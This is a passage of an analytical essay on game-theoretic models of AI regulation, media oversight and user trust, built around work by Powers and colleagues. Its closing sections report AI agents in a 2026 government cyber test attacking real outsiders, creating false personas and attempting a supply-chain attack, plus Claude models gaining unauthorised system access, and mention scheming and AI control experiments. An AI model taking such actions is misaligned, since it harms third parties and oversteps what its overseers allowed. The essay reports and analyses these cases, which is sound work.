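On these conditions alone, investigating developers looks like the better use of journalists' time. But it leaves no regulator to fall back on if the journalism stops. Balabanova and colleagues also assume that both kinds of investigation cost the same, though checking whether a developer's model is safe is probably much harder than checking whether an agency has carried out its inspections. They recommend making developers and regulators more transparent, as well as AI systems, to lower the cost of investigating. A secret review framework like the White House's raises that cost.

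Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, leave the government out of their model. Developers face no fines and can lose only customers. Users always adopt the AI, never adopt it, follow a free media outlet that is no more accurate than a coin toss, or pay for one that is usually right.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues give real cases of media pressure. Google adjusted its AI search answers after one that suggested putting glue on pizza spread online. After the news site Vox exposed contract clauses that stopped departing OpenAI staff from criticising the company, OpenAI dropped them. Both companies gave in to bad publicity, but neither case shows customers leaving, which is how the media exert pressure in the model.

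The good outlet makes developers safer, within limits. Safe AI is worth 0.4 to a user, and each sale is worth 0.4 to a developer. With an outlet that is right nine times in ten, cooperation survived as long as the information cost users less than about 0.35 and safety cost developers less than about 0.25. As either cost rises, the outlet has to be more accurate. If safety costs 0.2, developers have no reason to provide it unless the outlet is right more than 75 per cent of the time, even if every user follows it.

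Within those limits, the population still doesn't settle into a steady state. For example, if information costs 0.05, safety costs 0.2 and a user who adopts an unsafe product loses 0.8, paying for the good outlet beats blind adoption only while fewer than about 88 per cent of developers are safe. Developers stay safe only while more than 62.5 per cent of users follow the good outlet. Once nearly all products are safe, users cancel their subscriptions. Developers then stop making safe products, which makes the subscriptions worth buying again.

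This would happen even if information were free. An outlet that is wrong one time in ten sometimes warns people off safe products, so once about 95 per cent of developers were safe, users would still do better to adopt products without consulting it.

The cycle can also fail to start. The population cycled when half the developers were safe at the outset, but with 45 per cent it collapsed into unsafe AI that nobody used. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting mixes, with both costs at 0.1, and 38.6 per cent ended in that collapse. But in their simulations of small populations, occasional random changes of strategy let 100 users and 50 developers escape the collapsed state even when they all started in it.

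### When checking stops paying

Regulators who are offered rewards, users who pay to check AI systems and readers who pay for journalism all have a reason to look for unsafe AI while it is common, but they lose that reason once most AI is safe.

The discerning users in the work of Alalawi and colleagues seem to avoid this, as do the audiences in the work of Balabanova and colleagues. But in both papers, getting information doesn't reduce users' payoffs, and users can't choose to adopt blindly. If they could, and if getting information reduced their payoffs even slightly, then once every regulator was doing its job, blind adopters would do better than discerning users, who would dwindle. This weakens the claim that discerning users make trust last.

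A checker whose pay doesn't depend on finding offenders would avoid the problem. The judges of the Law Merchant charged for each enquiry, so they earned money even when traders were honest, as long as traders kept making enquiries. A public inspectorate with a fixed budget and a duty to examine a set share of developers every year would not need enquiries. None of these models includes such an inspectorate, though it is the most obvious body for a supporter of the regulation-first view to propose. Powers would presumably ask who makes sure that the inspectors do their job.

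### Language models in the players' seats

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) gave the user, developer and regulator roles from *Trust AI regulation?* to language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o in some runs and Mistral Large in others. In single-round games, letting users act on the regulator's reputation made the GPT-4o players more trusting and more compliant. It had the opposite effect on Mistral Large, whose users refused to adopt AI while its developers and regulators cut corners. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, whereas Mistral Large's cooperated less for a while and then recovered.

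Balabanova and colleagues used the same two models for their four-player game. When the reputational benefit was high enough, the commentators investigated, as the theory predicts. Regulators mostly did not enforce.

Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the players absorbed public distrust of institutions from their training data. Since swapping one 2024 model for another reversed the main result, these runs are weak evidence of how people or real regulators would behave.

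### What the models leave out

Powers and his co-authors chose the payoffs in all these papers for illustration and did not fit them to data. The thresholds show which quantities matter and in which direction, but not how large a government's fine should be or how many readers an investigative outlet needs.

Some of the omissions matter directly to Powers' argument. In the models, developers can't lobby a regulator, hire its staff or buy a newspaper, although he worries about this kind of influence. Bad media outlets behave randomly, whereas real ones may lean consistently for or against AI. Users follow only one outlet at a time. Developers don't race one another, and they can't move to a country with looser rules.

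The models also assume that unsafe AI harms only the people who adopt it, and that the only pressure on developers, apart from fines, comes from users refusing to adopt. The job applicant in Knowles and Richards' example cannot apply this pressure, because she does not decide whether the AI is adopted. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that covering biased decisions and other harms to society at large would need a substantially different model. In these models, discerning users and a well-informed public do little for people in her position, and the case for a regulator that acts on its own initiative is strongest for them.

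## Whether users can judge AI systems and developers can make them safe

Most of these models assume that a user who makes the effort to check a system learns what she needs to know, and that a developer who invests in safety gets a safe system. Powers himself has given reasons to doubt the first assumption. People who prioritize technical alignment doubt the second, because they think nobody yet knows how to build AI systems that reliably do what their developers intend.

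### Why a chatbot is not like a calculator

In *What's It Like to Trust an LLM*, Powers and colleagues reject the comparison that defenders of language models often make with pocket calculators, which people once feared would ruin children's mental arithmetic. A calculator does only arithmetic and always gives the same answer to the same sum, whereas a language model answers questions on all kinds of subjects, and its output is probabilistic and carries biases from its training data. It also produces phrases such as "let me think about it", which lead users to expect something like a person.

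Chatbot answers are also harder to check than a calculator's for two other reasons. A long calculation takes a while to type in and gives a short answer, whereas a chatbot can answer a one-line question with several pages. And most children learn arithmetic before they use a calculator, so they can tell when an answer looks wrong. Anyone with a keyboard and an internet connection can use a chatbot, at any age and before learning anything about the subject. Powers and colleagues conclude that users need to validate what a chatbot tells them but often lack the knowledge to do it.

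The monitoring cost varies from person to person. A solicitor can check a chatbot's summary of a lease in a few minutes, while a tenant may have to pay a solicitor to do it. Bashir and colleagues count verifying a language model's output as monitoring, but they gave all their users the same cost, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Better models make fewer mistakes but may not solve the problem, because a user who rarely catches a mistake has less reason to keep looking, and the mistakes that remain may be ones that only an expert would notice.

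### What a user would have to judge

Powers and colleagues use a general model of trust to analyse the decision to trust a language model. The general model is by Peter Lewis and Stephen Marsh, who also co-wrote the 2023 article. In it, someone deciding whether to trust looks for evidence of four qualities. Her attitude to risk and her situation also affect her decision.

| Criterion | What the user wants to know | Why a language model makes it hard to tell |
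|---|---|---|
| Competence | Can it do the job? | It sounds well informed even when the content is wrong |
| Predictability | Will it perform the same way next time? | Its output varies, and getting consistent results takes skill in prompting |
| Honesty and integrity | Does it tell the truth and behave properly? | Developers have trained models on authors' work without paying them, sometimes from pirate sites |
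| Willingness and benevolence | Does it act in my interest? | The company collects data on users and has investors to repay |

A knowledgeable user can test the first two criteria, which mostly concern the software. The last two largely concern the company, so asking the chatbot more questions won't show her whether they are met.

Powers and colleagues think proxy trust, where a user relies on an organisation she already trusts, often misleads people. They compare language models to cryptocurrencies, whose promoters asked people to transfer their trust in banks to the programmers of a blockchain. They argue that companies selling language models are similarly taking over the trust people had in non-profit sources of knowledge, without having earned it.

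### Reference letters and reviews

Powers and colleagues worry at least as much that generated text will weaken trust between people. They draw on evolutionary biology, where a signal is reliable if sending it takes resources that a less able individual couldn't spare. If a good reference letter takes a busy referee an hour, she will write one for a student she rates highly, but probably not for one she barely remembers. If a language model can write the letter in 30 seconds, she can send one for everybody, and the reader learns very little from it. CVs have lost value for the same reason. Powers and colleagues also suggest that putting effort into work may start to look like incompetence with the tools.

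Generated text also weakens what biologists call indirect reciprocity, in which people decide how to treat a stranger based on what third parties report. Online ratings are a large-scale form of it. Reviewers already tended to give everyone top marks, and generated reviews now sound so alike that readers learn little from them. Blackmailers have threatened restaurant owners with fake bad reviews, which a language model can fill with convincing detail. Perret and colleagues also expect language models to make it harder to tell real reviews from fake ones.

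The 2025 article proposes changing the signals. Referees could attach evidence for their claims or talk to the employer by phone. Universities could return to closed-book or oral examinations. Review sites could give more weight to reviewers who supply proof, such as evidence that they stayed at a hotel on the dates in question. Powers and colleagues think this is more promising than trying to detect AI-generated reviews.

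These repairs are sensible, but most of them require somebody to spend more time. An oral examination restores the signal, but it needs an examiner for every student. Proof of a stay shows that the reviewer was in the hotel, not that the review is fair, and a diner who threatens a restaurant with a bad review may well have a genuine receipt. None of these remedies helps anyone check a chatbot's answer.

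This is also in tension with Powers' own models of regulation. In *Trust AI regulation?*, discerning users act on regulators' reputations, which gives regulators a reason to enforce the rules. If language models make reputations easy to fake and leave people worse at judging them, users will be less able to play this role.

The two positions are partly compatible, because in the models not every user has to be discerning. In the numerical examples, about one discerning user in seven was enough to make enforcement worthwhile for regulators, and about one in nine was enough to keep developers building safe systems. Journalists or professional testers could also do some of the checking. But the models hold the monitoring cost fixed. If using AI erodes the skills that checking requires, this cost will rise as more people adopt AI. In the simulations by Bashir and colleagues, a higher monitoring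 cost turned safe development into unsafe development even with the same penalties.

Powers and colleagues offer little evidence that this deskilling is already happening. They cite some early findings of harm from using language models to teach reasoning and mathematics, and call for more research.

### How much people check now

Surveys of trust are a poor guide to whether people check AI systems. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of psychological research, cites a global survey of 48,340 people in which almost half said they were willing to trust AI. But people don't always act as they say. In a cross-cultural study also described there, participants reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements about as much after advice from either. This supports Powers' decision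 to define trust by what people do.

People's trust responds to how well a system works. According to Everett and colleagues, it falls quickly when people see an algorithm make mistakes, especially on tasks they consider easy. A meta-analysis they cite found that performance predicted trust in all five categories of AI it covered, though less strongly for chatbots and social robots than for general algorithms and automated vehicles. Trust therefore seems less closely tied to performance for the kind of system that worries Powers most.

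In other experiments in the review, people relied too much on AI when making risky financial decisions or telling enemy combatants from civilians. In simulated flights, people with AI recommendations made more errors than people without them. Everett and colleagues conclude that trust should match how trustworthy a system is, which is close to Powers' aim. They think this takes regulation and oversight.

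The evidence on verification itself is thinner. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, cites earlier work showing that users rarely verify a language model's answers systematically. Users tend to trust an answer that includes references, even fabricated ones, and their trust typically drops once they look the references up and find them wrong. A list of references used to show that a writer had probably done some reading, so it is another signal that language models have made less reliable.

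Younger adults may be warier of AI than older adults. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) presented a simulated language model to 1,530 adults in the United States. They varied whether it answered in text alone or in text and speech, and whether it called itself "I" or "the system". Participants aged 18 to 26 rated it less human-like, less trustworthy and less accurate than older participants did. This is some evidence against the fear that people who grow up with AI will believe whatever it tells them. But it doesn't show that younger adults are better at spotting wrong answers, since they may doubt every answer equally.

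The models require a different number, the share of users who check at a given cost. Perret and colleagues propose an experiment to measure it. Participants would take advice from a chatbot and could pay to verify it, while the experimenters varied how often the advice was correct. Without such results, it is hard to say whether real users are above or below the thresholds of one in seven and one in nine.

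### If developers cannot choose safety

In these models, developers decide whether to build safe AI and know what it will cost. On the technical-alignment-first view, they don't yet have that choice for the most capable systems, because they can shape a system's behaviour through training but can't be sure what it will do in situations they haven't tested. A fine would then punish a developer for something it didn't know how to prevent, and a user who checks would learn only that the system behaved well this time.

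Alignment tests have to establish whether a model will misbehave when it gets the opportunity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this "a significantly harder scientific problem" than measuring what a model can do, as ordinary capability tests do, and says alignment tests are "still nascent". Its account supports the premise behind the view that technical work should come before regulation, though AISI doesn't state that view itself.

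Some evidence is more encouraging. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier models and found no confirmed case of research sabotage. Such tests are new, so how reassuring this result is depends on how far one trusts them.

A small change to the game in *Trust or Check?* shows how the technical objection would affect Powers' argument. Suppose that a developer who pays for safety succeeds with probability q, and otherwise releases an unsafe system and still pays the penalty. If safety costs c, paying for it is worthwhile only when the penalty exceeds c/q. In the table, safety costs 0.5 and each sale is worth 4, as in the original game, and every user adopts and every developer tries to be safe.

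| Chance that safety work succeeds | Penalty at which trying breaks even | Share of systems still unsafe | Developer's profit at that penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.5 | 0% | 3.5 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 50% | 3 |
| 1 in 4 | 2 | 75% | 2 |
| 1 in 10 | 5 | 90% | −1 |

The objection is right that penalties can't make AI safe when nobody knows how to do it. They can make developers try, but much of that effort fails. In the last row, however, the developer loses money whether or not it pays for safety, so it would do better not to release the system. Checking also remains useful. With the level of harm in Bashir and colleagues' simulations, users do better to refuse AI once fewer than one system in six is safe, and someone has to check systems to find out whether that is the case. Penalties and checks could therefore keep unsafe AI off the market even if they couldn't make it safe.

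Developers in the published game cannot hold a product back, and Powers has been unsympathetic to the idea in practice. In *The Stuff We Swim in*, Powers and colleagues describe senior researchers' calls for a halt in AI development as "pusillanimous and self-exculpating" (roughly, cowardly and self-excusing). They don't explain what would be wrong with a halt. They say that commentators often fall into two camps, one that expects regulation and explainable AI to solve the problem and another that thinks AI is uncontrollable and will destroy society. Someone who puts technical alignment first need not belong to either, because she can believe that control is possible but not yet achieved.

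Powers and colleagues end the 2023 article by arguing that safety is a property of what the people and organisations behind AI design and intend, not of AI itself. They have good reason to insist on this distinction. Everett and colleagues report a similar concern among critics of the phrase "trustworthy AI", who think it shifts responsibility from developers to their products. But a developer with good intentions can still produce a design that doesn't work, and Powers and colleagues say little about that case in the article.

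Powers' later papers come closer to the technical view. Perret and colleagues treat the AI system, rather than the company behind it, as the player that cheats when they compare scheming with trust-based defection. They suggest using AI control experiments to set the payoffs in their model. In these experiments, one team tries to get harmful behaviour past safeguards that another team designed. The model could then help work out how often to audit a system that might be scheming.

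In the 2024 preprint of *Trust AI regulation?*, Alalawi and colleagues also concede that companies have had "relatively limited success making generative AI systems fundamentally safer". A supporter of the technical view could quote this as an admission that the success rate in the table is low. But Alalawi and colleagues attribute the limited success largely to competition. Companies racing to build larger models have less time to study the smaller ones, and scaling takes staff and computing power that could have gone to safety research. If that is right, the success rate depends partly on how much developers spend on safety, which institutions can change. This is probably Powers's best reply, although it doesn't show that more spending would solve the problem in time.

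### A model that attacked outsiders during a test

In July 2026, AISI ran a routine test of how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and found that agents running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 actions. Among other things, the agents set up false personas online and tried to slip harmful code into a piece of open-source software. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, and hadn't told it to stay off the internet.

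In early August, according to Axios, the researchers did not yet know when the agent had realised its actions were real, or to what extent it had believed the scenario was fictional. Anthropic said it was also investigating, and that the incident showed the need for a wider discussion of how to test more capable agents safely. In October, AISI published an investigation into why the model had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on.

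Someone who puts technical alignment first would point out that Anthropic had little to gain from this behaviour and a reputation to lose. A larger fine would not obviously have prevented it. The researchers could also see what the agent had done but did not know whether it believed its targets were real. An agent that attacks only when it believes it is in an exercise poses a different risk from one that knowingly attacks strangers. This casts doubt on the models' assumption that a check reveals the truth.

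Powers' papers predate the incident, so his reading of it can only be inferred. He would probably start with the people involved, who connected the model to the internet and turned off its safeguards. He could add that a public body caught and disclosed the problem. He could also cite Anthropic's record that summer. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three separate incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after someone had misconfigured a test environment. Anthropic then made itself easier to check by agreeing to let METR, an independent evaluator, read the transcripts and interview staff, who could share confidential information.

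The testers' loose test conditions explain how the attack in the AISI incident could reach outsiders, but not why the model took unauthorized action against them. The technical view is probably stronger on this point, though its case is weaker if the agent believed that everything was fictional.

The incident also complicates the advice to make checking less burdensome. Alalawi and colleagues had recommended that other governments take note of Britain's investment in this same institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. In their models, checking burdens only the person who does it. In this incident, the check put strangers at risk, and AISI could have avoided that only by containing the model better, which is partly a technical problem.
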